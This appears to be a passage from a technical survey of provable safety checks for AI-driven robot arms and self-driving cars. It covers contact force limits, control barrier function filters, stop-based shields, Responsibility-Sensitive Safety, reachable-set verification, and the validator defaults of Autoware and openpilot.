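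Researchers have criticised the half-the-mass rule from both sides. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) finds that it usually overestimates the robot's mass and so slows the robot unnecessarily. Zanella and colleagues agree that it is usually too cautious but warn that it can also underestimate the mass in some poses. They recommend calculating the mass that the arm presents in the direction of contact, $u$:

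$$m_u(q) = \left(u^\top J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^\top u\right)^{-1},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian and $M$ is the matrix of the arm's inertia. A fully stretched arm shows why the pose matters. The hand cannot yield along the length of the arm, so its effective mass in that direction becomes extremely large. The calculation requires an accurate model of the arm and its load, and a check also has to know the likely direction of contact.

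The two papers disagree about whether the assumed type of collision also makes the limit too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* points out that the specification assumes a collision with no bounce, while real collisions usually involve a little. Zanella and colleagues reply that any bounce comes after the moment of greatest compression and so cannot change the peak force, which is correct within the two-mass model.

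The limits also depend on which body part the arm hits and what it hits with. The limit for the face is only 65 newtons, even for short impacts, so the same Franka arm may move at 0.15 m/s near a face that can recoil and 0.10 m/s near one that cannot. An installer who has no way to track body parts has to assume that any contact could be with the face.

Sharp objects are more dangerous than blunt ones because they concentrate the force on a small area. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) limit the energy of an impact on a trapped hand to 0.49 joules for a blunt surface and 0.02 joules for an edge. They also criticise a mode in the 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg carries about 0.17 joules, more than eight times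 their limit for an edge.

The force limits rest largely on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. The specification doubles most of these values for short impacts. It also includes the person's speed towards the arm in the impact speed. If the arm moves at 0.7 m/s and somebody swings a hand into it at 1 m/s, the impact speed is 1.7 m/s, which is above the limit of 1.39 m/s. Thumm and colleagues, like most researchers who use this method, assume that people do not swing a hand into the arm.

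### Control barrier functions

The separation and force rules both limit the arm's speed, and a check can enforce these limits by slowing the arm along its planned path. A control barrier function can also change the arm's direction, so the arm can go around an obstacle where slowing down alone would leave it stuck.

AEGIS, a safety filter for VLA models from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, is a typical example. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. AEGIS draws an ellipsoid around the robot's hand and another around an obstacle, and $h$ is based on the distance between them. The filter then requires

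$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at $h = 0$ it may not shrink at all. If the machine starts in a safe state and the condition holds at every moment, $h$ never becomes negative.

The filter sends whichever command meets this condition and is closest to the model's output. When the commands are velocities, the condition is linear in the command, so finding the closest one is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

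Suppose a hand moves along a line towards a fixed obstacle and must stay at least 0.1 m away from it. If the gap is $d$, the margin is $h = d - 0.1$. A command to approach at speed $u$ shrinks the gap at that speed, so $\dot h = -u$, and the condition becomes $u \le \alpha h$. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the gap is 0.3 m, the margin is 0.2 m and the hand may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. If the model outputs 0.5 m/s, the filter sends 0.4 m/s. The filter leaves a command to approach at 0.2 m/s, or any command to retreat, unchanged.

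If the model keeps outputting 0.5 m/s, the margin shrinks as $0.2e^{-2t}$. It is about 2.7 cm after one second and never reaches zero. If the hand can also move sideways and the model outputs 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s to the side, the filter reduces only the forward part, so the hand keeps its sideways speed and may move past the obstacle.

$\alpha$ must be small enough that the robot can brake as hard as the filter requires. While the filter is slowing the hand, the required deceleration is $\alpha u$, which is initially 0.8 m/s² in this example. If $\alpha$ were 20 per second, the hand could continue at 0.5 m/s until its margin was 2.5 cm, but it would then need to brake at 10 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 3.3 m/s² would cross the boundary even though every command satisfied the condition. For that robot at 0.5 m/s, $\alpha$ should be at most about 6.7 per second.

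A slow control loop creates a similar problem. With $\alpha$ at 20 and a margin of 2 cm, the condition permits 0.4 m/s. If the next command comes a tenth of a second later, the hand travels 4 cm and ends 2 cm past the boundary. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses a step-by-step version of the condition, which requires the margin after each step to be at least a fixed fraction of the margin before it. If the fraction is 0.8, the permitted speed in this example is 0.04 m/s, and the hand does not cross the boundary.

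#### Why distance alone may not be enough

Distance is a natural choice for $h$, but it is not always a valid barrier function. The joint in the previous section that was moving at 2 rad/s with 0.15 rad left had a positive distance to its end stop and could no longer avoid it. Nakamura and colleagues describe a standard way to account for this, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. If $\ell(s)$ is the margin in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the value

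$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the joint that could not stop, $\ell$ is positive and $V$ is negative. $V$ is a valid barrier function, but the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, which makes an exact calculation impractical for a whole arm.

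Neural networks can approximate $V$ for much larger problems and can handle dangers that a simple distance can't measure, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Nakamura and colleagues trained such a filter on camera images that people had labelled as safe or failed. They found that such labels tend to produce a function that is nearly flat until just before the failure, so the filter cannot rank actions by safety until it is almost too late. Their training method smooths the function, but the result is still an approximation. It may be useful for spills, where no exact formula exists, but it lacks the formal guarantee that a distance filter can offer.

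#### Protecting the rest of the arm

The proof for AEGIS covers only the hand and one obstacle, not the elbow or the rest of the arm.

*VLPSA* extends the barrier to the whole arm. It builds a map of occupied space from depth cameras, then solves Poisson's equation over the free space. For any arrangement of obstacles, the solution is a single smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive everywhere between them. Between two walls, for example, it forms an arch that is highest in the middle.

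The filter then applies the barrier condition at many points on the arm's surface. Checking only those points would leave the surface between them unprotected, so the method enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points. With a spacing of 2 cm, each obstacle grows by 2 cm. A finer set of points wastes less space but adds more conditions to solve.

An object in the gripper gets its own points, placed on a volume that encloses it. The proof holds only if the object stays fixed in the gripper and inside that volume, which is not the case if a long tool slips or swings. An object being picked up from a table starts outside the safe set because it is touching the table. The barrier condition pushes it back towards that set, but the guarantee of no collision applies only once the object is clear.

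### Accepting a motion only if a stop follows it

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which includes Jakob Thumm, developed the SARA shield. It accepts a new piece of motion only if the arm could still stop safely afterwards, and it does not need a barrier function.

In each control cycle, the shield takes the next step of the planned motion and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It then computes every place the arm could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking error. It does the same for each part of the person's body, assuming that the person may move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s and allowing for measurement errors and delays. If the two regions do not overlap at any time, the arm carries out the step and the shield stores the braking manoeuvre. Otherwise, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre stored after the last successful test.

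The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and from then on always has a stored stop that has passed the test. If a person suddenly steps forward, the next test may fail, but the stored stop remains safe because the earlier test already covered every such step.

A rough calculation for the earlier robot shows how the required gap changes with speed. The arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 s to stop, and has a 6 ms control cycle. During one cycle and the stop, it travels about 0.16 m, while the person can travel 0.49 m. The step passes if the gap is more than about 0.65 m plus allowances for measurement. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, 0.14 m plus the same allowances is enough.

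This earlier version of the shield forbids any contact with a moving arm. Thumm and colleagues extend it to allow gentle contact. For each link and body part, the motion must pass one of three tests:

- no contact can happen
- contact can happen, but the person can recoil and the energy is below the limit for free contact
- the arm could trap the person, but the energy is below the stricter limit for trapped contact

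To tell free from trapped contact, the shield checks whether the body part could be between the link and a fixed surface, or between two links. It rules out trapping if the gap is wider than the body part or if the link is moving away from the surface. Body parts can be stacked, such as one hand on top of the other, so the shield adds up the widths of parts that might touch. The check needs an up-to-date map of every surface that could trap someone. Without one, the shield may apply the free-contact limit to someone who has no room to recoil.

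An arm can do much more useful work if gentle contact is allowed. In simulations with recorded human movements, the arm covered about 93% of the path it would cover unchecked when it used the extended shield, which permits such contact. It covered 59% with the version that forbids contact and 7% with a fixed stop zone of 1.17 m.

### What the proofs take for granted

The proof for AEGIS assumes that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the hand and the obstacle. The software that builds the obstacle's ellipsoid does not ensure this. To remove stray measurements, it discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, then keeps only the largest cluster. That may work well for a milk carton, but with a frying pan the discarded points could include the end of the handle, and the hand could hit the handle without violating the barrier condition.

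AEGIS also uses a vision-language model to identify the single most critical obstacle. If the model picks a carton when the robot is about to hit a glass, the guarantee covers only the carton. *VLPSA* doesn't depend on this choice, but its guarantee holds only if its map shows every obstacle as at least as large as it really is. The map fails this condition if one object hides another or if the depth cameras miss a transparent object.

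Assumptions about people are harder to verify than assumptions about objects. In the first example, a person who lunges at 2.5 m/s covers 1 m in the 0.4 s before the robot stops, which raises the required distance from 1.19 to 1.55 m. A fence or a narrow entrance can make the assumed speed more realistic, but no calculation by the robot can guarantee that a person won't exceed it.

The motion model also has to be right, as it does for joint limits. *VLPSA* relies on the arm's own controller to follow the filtered joint speeds closely, and the SARA shield relies on a known bound on the tracking error. A payload heavier than the model assumes can invalidate both assumptions, and also increases the energy of an impact.

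Finally, the calculation has to finish on time. Thumm and colleagues report an average of 0.41 milliseconds for the SARA shield, well within their robot's 6-millisecond cycle, but an average does not rule out occasional delays. Their version of an older method, which they did not optimise for speed, averaged 1 millisecond with a standard deviation of 5. This is only possible if some calculations took longer than 6 milliseconds. A stop-based shield can treat a late result as a failed test and carry out the stored stop. A barrier filter has no stored stop, so unless a developer adds one, the arm may continue with an old command.

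### When no command satisfies every constraint

The optimisation in a barrier filter can have no solution. The mildest kind of conflict is between safety and the task, for instance when the model wants to put a cup exactly where someone's arm is. *VLPSA* deals with this by relaxing the task. It measures the tracking error with a function $V$ (unrelated to the reachability value above) and normally requires $V$ to shrink at a set rate $\gamma$. It then adds a slack variable $\delta$, which allows the error to shrink more slowly or even grow. If $v_{\text{model}}$ stands for the proposed joint speeds and $v$ for those the filter sends, the problem becomes

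$$\min_{v,\ \delta \ge 0}\ \|v - v_{\text{model}}\|^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i \ge -\alpha_i h_i \ \text{ and } \ \dot V \le -\gamma V + \delta .$$

The number $p$ sets how heavily the filter penalizes departures from the task. The safety conditions have no slack, so they hold whenever some command can satisfy them. The arm may stop making progress and wait in front of the obstacle indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when to end the attempt.

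Slack on the task does not help if two safety conditions contradict each other. Suppose a person approaches the one-dimensional hand from the earlier example at 1.6 m/s, with $\alpha$ still at 2 per second. With a margin of 0.2 m, the condition lets the gap shrink at 0.4 m/s at most, so the hand must retreat at 1.2 m/s or more. If there is also a cabinet behind the hand, with a margin of 0.3 m, the hand may approach the cabinet at no more than 0.6 m/s, and no speed satisfies both conditions. Even without the cabinet, the hand cannot retreat fast enough if the arm's top speed is below 1.2 m/s.

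A developer can also add slack to the safety conditions so that the software always returns a command. If both conditions carry the same penalty, the optimiser exceeds both limits by the same amount and the hand retreats at 0.9 m/s. The gap to the person then closes at 0.7 m/s instead of the permitted 0.4, and the gap to the cabinet at 0.9 instead of 0.6, so neither guarantee holds. A much heavier penalty on the person's condition would make the hand retreat at nearly 1.2 m/s and probably hit the cabinet, which is usually better than hitting the person. Because these penalties determine what the robot hits but look like ordinary tuning values in the code, a deployer should ask whether any safety condition has slack and how the developer set the penalties.

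The SARA shield always has a command available because it can use the stored stop. This guarantee depends partly on its definition of safety, which counts a stationary arm as safe even if the person then walks into it. In the example with the cabinet, the shield would have started braking earlier and would not have tried to retreat. Treating a stationary arm as safe is usually reasonable for a blunt arm and a walking person, but less so if the arm is holding a knife at chest height.

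Stopping can also prolong an injury, for example by keeping pressure on a hand that the arm has already trapped against a table. Thumm and colleagues designed the shield to limit the initial impact and leave the sustained force to a separate reaction. In their experiments, that reaction used a force sensor on the robot's hand and responded within 0.1 s. A sensor there may not detect a person trapped by the robot's elbow.

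## Checking a vehicle's planned path: what can be proved

A manufacturer can specify most of a robot arm's limits in advance, but a car's limits also depend on the road, because the grip of the surface limits how much force the tyres can exert.

### Steering, acceleration and grip

A check receives the planned path as a series of points with a speed at each, and works out the curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the radius of the bend) from the positions. To follow a curve, the front wheels must turn by an angle $\delta$ that satisfies

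$$\tan\delta = L\kappa,$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles. If $L$ is 2.8 m and the wheels turn up to 35 degrees, the tightest possible curve has a radius of about 4 m.

At road speeds, a limit on sideways acceleration, $v^2\kappa$, is much stricter. With a limit of 3 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s,

$$\kappa \le \frac{3}{20^2} = 0.0075 \text{ per metre},$$

so the check rejects any curve with a radius under about 133 m. The wheels turn by only 1.2 degrees in that curve. A check that tested only the steering angle would also pass the 4-metre curve at 20 m/s, which needs a sideways acceleration of 100 m/s², ten times that of gravity.

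The car also needs time to turn its wheels. If the path goes from straight to the 133-metre curve over a distance of 10 m, the car has half a second, so its sideways jerk is 6 m/s³ and the wheels turn at 2.4 degrees a second. If the path does the same over 2 m, both numbers are five times as large. In general, the sideways jerk is

$$j = v^3\frac{d\kappa}{ds} + 3va\kappa,$$

where $d\kappa/ds$ is how fast the curvature changes along the path and $a$ is the forward acceleration.

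Turning and braking both use the tyres' grip, so a car in a tight bend cannot brake at full strength, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out. On a flat road, the two accelerations together must satisfy

$$\sqrt{a_{\text{side}}^2 + a_{\text{brake}}^2} \le \mu g,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². If $\mu$ is 0.8, roughly a dry road, a car in the 133-metre curve at 20 m/s can still brake at about 7.2 m/s². If $\mu$ is 0.4, it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², and if $\mu$ is 0.2, it cannot follow the curve at all. A check that limits the two accelerations separately can pass a path that needs more grip than the tyres have.

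### A safe distance from the car ahead

A check on the distance to other vehicles needs assumptions about what their drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose a set of assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS expresses ordinary rules mathematically, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, and they wanted an alternative to test mileage. They estimated that showing a system causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) still lists RSS among the ways to check learned driving planners.

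The basic rule covers one car following another. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$. The follower takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may be accelerating at up to $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. If the follower starts at speed $v_r$, it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ before braking and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It needs a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ to stop. The car ahead, which starts at $v_f$, stops after $v_f^2/2b_f$. The gap has to cover the difference:

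$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower responds in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s². The car ahead may brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is

$$10.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}.$$

At 20 m/s, a car covers this in about two seconds, so the result matches the familiar two-second rule.

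Assuming 6 m/s² of braking for the follower instead of 4 cuts the gap to 22 m. But if the car keeps that gap and then brakes at only 4 m/s² in an emergency, perhaps because its brakes have overheated, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s. The deployer should therefore assume the braking the car can achieve in the worst conditions it will drive in.

The follower also can't know how good the other car's brakes are. Assuming a higher $b_f$ is more cautious, and with no upper limit the rule assumes the car ahead could stop instantly and requires a gap of 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they define what one driver may reasonably assume about another, and that the values can differ for wet or icy roads.

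### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, and the follower must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The car ahead must not brake harder than $b_f$.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the SARA shield. The car starts driving only when the gap is safe, and no collision can happen while the gap remains safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response is the behaviour that the formula allowed for, so the follower stops in time or the gap becomes safe again. The same argument applies from then on.

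RSS also avoids most of the conflicts that can leave a barrier filter without a solution. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the follower satisfies every limit by obeying the lowest. RSS never requires a car to speed up for one approaching from behind, because that could conflict with braking for one in front. The requirements can still conflict at junctions and merges, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add right-of-way rules.

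The sideways rule works the same way. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake until neither is moving sideways. A small margin must remain between them. Suppose one car drifts towards its neighbour at 0.5 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, and both cars can accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s² and brake sideways at 0.8 m/s². The drifting car covers 0.5 m and the neighbour about 0.03 m, so with a margin of 0.1 m they need to start 0.63 m apart.

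Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The distance that became unsafe last determines the response. If one car is behind the other and the gap shrinks, the rear car must brake. If they are side by side and one drifts towards the other, both must stop moving towards each other. For cars driving towards each other in one lane, the gap must be at least the sum of both stopping distances, which is about 131 m with the numbers from the earlier example.

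When a car cuts in a few metres ahead of another, the sideways distance becomes unsafe after the distance along the road does, so the car cutting in is responsible. If it does not respond properly, the other car must still try to avoid a crash by braking or swerving, provided it can do so without breaking the rules towards anyone else. To plan this manoeuvre, the other car assumes the car cutting in will keep its present acceleration.

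### Not causing a crash is different from never being in one

If all road users follow these rules, there are no collisions. If only one car follows them, it provably won't cause a crash, but other cars can still hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which may have nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. They point out that the only way to rule this out is to keep the car parked.

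The formula's proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead can, and Koopman and colleagues show that the formula can permit too small a gap when this assumption is false. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the follower can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s². The follower then stops after 37.8 m and the car ahead after 50 m, so the formula permits a gap of zero. But the follower gains 0.75 m on the car ahead before it brakes and another 1.1 m before it has slowed to the other car's speed. The cars therefore collide while braking unless the gap is at least 1.9 m. Koopman and colleagues add this case to the formula.

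A correct proof also does not guarantee correct software. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the lengthwise rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof about moving systems. The researchers then converted the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. They also used the model to derive monitors that check whether a simulated car behaves as the model assumes.

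### Reachable sets and fail-safe paths

RSS mainly tests distances along and across lanes. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff test the whole area each road user could occupy. Their method closely resembles the SARA shield, which comes from the same research group.

The check starts with the measured position and speed of every detected road user, including possible measurement errors. It then computes each road user's reachable set, which contains every state the road user could be in at a given later time. To keep this set small, the check assumes that each road user has a maximum acceleration, does not reverse in a lane, does not accelerate beyond a set speed, and does not move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks one of these assumptions, the check stops applying that assumption to them.

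The set still grows quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s² will be between 16 and 24 m further along the road after one second. After three seconds, it could be anywhere from 25 to 84 m along, even assuming it never exceeds 30 m/s. A check that required the planner's entire path to avoid such areas would reject most ordinary driving.

Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the planner's path, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. In their motorway example, the manoeuvre is a swerve onto the shoulder. The software searches for the latest point at which the car can still begin the manoeuvre, because a late start interferes least with the planner. It then computes the area the car could occupy along this path, allowing for steering errors, sensor noise and disturbances. The car proceeds only if this area never overlaps with the area any other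 road user could occupy. Otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre it last stored.

This method adds a complete, tested escape path, which may include a swerve, whereas the basic RSS rule requires the following vehicle only to brake. The same overlap test works for pedestrians and junctions, while RSS needs extra definitions for different road layouts.

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. As with RSS, someone else can still cause one. In simulated tests on critical situations recorded in city traffic, the car followed only safe paths even when its planner ignored all other traffic, according to Inverse's summary of the paper. Althoff, quoted by the Technical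 University of Munich (2020), said the check did not make the car drive any worse in these simulations. Both claims come from the method's developers. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had earlier tested a version of the method in drives with a real car.

The guarantee depends on the limits assumed for how other people move. In their demonstration, Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². A pedestrian who starts from rest at that rate covers 1.2 m in two seconds. Someone who steps off the kerb and reaches 1.4 m/s within a second covers about 2.1 m in the same time, and could leave the area the check computed.

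### Objections about friction, slope and uncertainty

RSS and fail-safe paths both require a figure for how hard the car can brake, but Koopman and colleagues argue that nobody knows it exactly. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for their study as part of a joint project with them, so the criticism did not come from opponents of RSS.

Slope is one of the complications. On a downhill road at an angle $\theta$, the strongest possible braking is

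$$b = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

A 10% downhill slope reduces the available braking from 7.8 to about 6.8 m/s² when $\mu$ is 0.8. When $\mu$ is 0.1, as on ice, the available braking on the same slope is zero, so the car will not slow down however hard it brakes.

Worn tyres or wet brakes can also weaken braking, and the car ahead may have better brakes than the check assumes. Knowing the road's average condition isn't enough either, because the cars may be on different surfaces. The car ahead could brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. There is also always a small chance that several sensor readings in a row are badly wrong.

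Koopman and colleagues calculate the required gap at 25 m/s for different combinations of brakes and road surface. It ranges from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very weak brakes, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one whose braking has no assumed upper limit. Using the largest value everywhere would make the car useless on a dry road. Putting probabilities into the formula would give shorter gaps, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

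Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proposal to use different values for wet or icy roads partly answers this objection, but the car still has to identify which kind of road it is on. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which the car may drive into many small categories, such as flat dry road or steep icy road. Engineers can then prove a safe distance for each category. The car chooses the current category from evidence such as temperature, maps and recent weather. As they acknowledge, uncertainty remains, but only about whether the car has chosen the right category.

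The car also has to change category early enough. In one row of Koopman and colleagues' results, the required gap is 40.5 m when the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more, and 338 m when it might manage only 0.1 g. A car that follows at 45 m and suddenly reaches ice cannot create almost 300 m of extra space. They suggest switching category in advance, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. Slowing down beforehand also shortens the required gap, from 338 m to about 67 m at 10 m/s.

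Perception errors need separate treatment. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites several attempts to account for them, including an extension called PURSS.

### Autoware's validator, test by test

Autoware's current version can use either its rule-based planner or a learned one called Diffusion Planner, and the Autoware Foundation states that the planning validator runs after either one. Only two of the validator's four modules use data about other road users. One checks for collisions at intersections, and the other checks for collisions from behind. The third module checks how old the path is, and the fourth checks the path's shape and whether it fits the car's current motion.

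Besides rejecting invalid numbers and testing curvature and sideways acceleration, the path-shape module applies these limits by default:

| Test | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring points | 100 m |
| Change of direction between neighbouring points | 2 rad (115 degrees) |
| Forward acceleration and braking | 9.8 m/s² each |
| Sideways jerk | 7 m/s³ |
| Steering angle | 1.414 rad (81 degrees) |
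| Steering rate | 10 rad/s (573 degrees a second) |
| Difference between planned and actual speed | 100 m/s |
| Distance from the car to the path, sideways | 100 m |
| Distance from the car to the path, lengthwise | 2 m |
| Difference between the car's heading and the path's | 90 degrees, tested only if the path's heading has just changed by more than 0.1 rad |
| Length of the path ahead | enough to stop at 5 m/s², less 2 m |
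| Jump from the previous path | 0.5 m sideways, 1 m forwards, 0.1 m backwards |

Most of these limits will catch a corrupted path but not dangerous driving. No ordinary car can turn its front wheels by 81 degrees, and the speed test would pass a plan to travel at 300 km/h from a standstill. At 20 m/s, the default sideways limit of 9.8 m/s² permits a curve with a radius of 41 m, compared with 133 m for a limit of 3 m/s². The module tests turning and braking separately, so a path can use the full 9.8 m/s² for each. Such a path needs 13.9 m/s² in total, which requires a friction coefficient of about 1.4. An installer should replace these defaults with figures for the actual car and road. The documentation gives the three acceleration tests the same setting names, so the installer must also find out which test each setting changes.

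According to the Autoware Foundation, the jerk test leaves out the part of the formula that depends on changing curvature. A path that goes from straight to the 133-metre curve in 2 m, at a constant 20 m/s, has a jerk of 30 m/s³, but the test calculates zero. The documentation gives the remaining part as $3v^2a\kappa$, which has one factor of speed too many and so does not have the units of jerk. If the code follows the documentation, a car braking at only 1 m/s² in the same curve at the same speed would fail with a value of 9 instead of the correct 0.45.

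The Autoware Foundation's *Control Validator* describes a second check, which runs after the controller has turned the path into steering and speed commands. It calculates sideways jerk from the steering rate, assuming constant speed, so it covers the part the first check leaves out. It also tests whether the car's predicted path strays too far from the planned one.

#### Intersections

The Autoware Foundation's *Intersection Collision Checker* module finds the point where the car's path crosses another lane. It estimates how soon the car and each approaching vehicle will reach that point, calculating that vehicle's speed from measured obstacle points. If the two arrival times stay less than one second apart for half a second, the module triggers an emergency stop.

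By default, the module ignores anything more than 50 m away. Suppose the car is approaching the crossing point at 5 m/s and an oncoming vehicle is approaching it at 20 m/s, so that both would arrive together. The other vehicle comes within range two seconds before they meet. After the half-second delay, the car has 7.5 m left and needs to brake at about 1.7 m/s², which is easy on a dry road. If the module also needs time to estimate the other vehicle's speed, the car has to brake harder. A deployer on faster roads would need a longer range.

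#### Vehicles from behind

Autoware Foundation's *Rear Collision Checker* covers turns and merges, where a cyclist or another car might approach from behind. It checks the blind spot using time to collision and the neighbouring lane using an RSS calculation. By default, it assumes that drivers in the neighbouring lane react within 1.2 s, travel at up to 16.6 m/s and brake at 2 m/s². If the car merges at 10 m/s and brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and the driver behind does not accelerate, the RSS formula requires a gap of about 76 m.

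By default, the module tests only the left blind spot. This suits countries that drive on the left, where a car turning left can trap a cyclist against the kerb. Deployers in countries that drive on the right would have to enable the right-side test.

By default, the module also skips the test if the car can no longer stop before the point where the paths cross. The developers chose this to avoid unnecessary warnings, but it means the module gives no warning in some of the most dangerous cases, when the car might still slow down before a collision.

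None of the four modules checks the gap to the car ahead in the same lane, although keeping a safe gap is the first rule of RSS. An older version of the Autoware Foundation's documentation listed a time-to-collision test as still to be written, and the current path-shape module has no such test. The planner or some other part of the system has to keep that gap, so anyone deploying a learned planner should find out which part does.

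### What openpilot enforces on its microcontroller

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai. It steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road. Its neural network runs on one computer, and a separate microcontroller called the panda sits between that computer and the car's internal network.

The panda first checks whether the driver has handed over control. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, it sends driving commands to the car only after the driver has turned on cruise control, and blocks them immediately if the driver presses the brake pedal or cancels cruise control. In the standard version that the post describes, pressing the accelerator also blocks them immediately.

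The panda also limits how strongly and how quickly openpilot can act on the car. The limits depend on the car model, because some cars accept a steering angle and others a steering force. Developers must also use only the commands that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the car's built-in limits still apply.

comma.ai's *Safety* page explains that the steering limits follow international standards for driver assistance. At maximum steering, the car takes 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways. This corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s², which at 20 m/s means a curve with a radius of about 160 m.

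This limit is meant to give the driver time to react. Whether 0.9 s is enough depends on the driver. Someone who takes 1.2 s, the reaction time that Autoware assumes for other drivers, would be about 1.8 m off course before starting to correct. An ordinary-width car in a 3.5-metre lane has less than a metre on each side, so it would already be partly in the next lane. openpilot therefore also uses a camera to monitor the driver's attention.

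None of the panda's tests involves other road users. If the neural network fails to notice a stationary lorry and keeps driving towards it, its commands break no limit, so the panda lets them through. comma.ai relies on the driver to catch such failures, and writes in its post that in such a system "doing nothing is always a safe option". A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its check would need a tested stopping path like the one Pek and colleagues store.

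comma.ai lets other developers change the neural network freely because the limits do not depend on it. If they modify the safety code, they may not use the openpilot name, and their version must still pass all the safety tests. comma.ai bans developers who break its rules from its servers, but the modified software can still run in a car.

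## Controlled tests of checks on AI-driven robot arms

To test a safety filter, researchers run the same policy (the trained model that chooses the robot's actions) on the same tasks with and without the filter, and count collisions and completed tasks. Most of these trials use $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence.

Hu and colleagues published the earliest of these tests in December 2025. Their AEGIS filter checks only the hand against one obstacle, which it locates only once, before the arm moves. Later work addressed these limits. *Your Model Already Knows* updates the obstacles at every step, and *VLPSA* protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) protects the gripper, wrist and forearm from a moving obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026)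 keeps a filter like AEGIS but trains the policy to cope with the filter's corrections.

In each pair below, the first number is without the filter and the second is with it.

| Trial | Source of obstacle positions | Attempts per setting | Attempts with a collision | Completed tasks | Time the filter adds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: simulation, still obstacles | Cameras, once at the start | 1,600 | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms |
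| *Your Model Already Knows*: simulation, still obstacles | Cameras, every step | 1,600 | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% | 49 ms |
| *Your Model Already Knows*: simulation, moving obstacles | Cameras, every step | 800 | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 49 ms |
| *VLPSA*: simulation, still obstacles | Noise-free depth measurements | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 8.5 ms (hardware version) |
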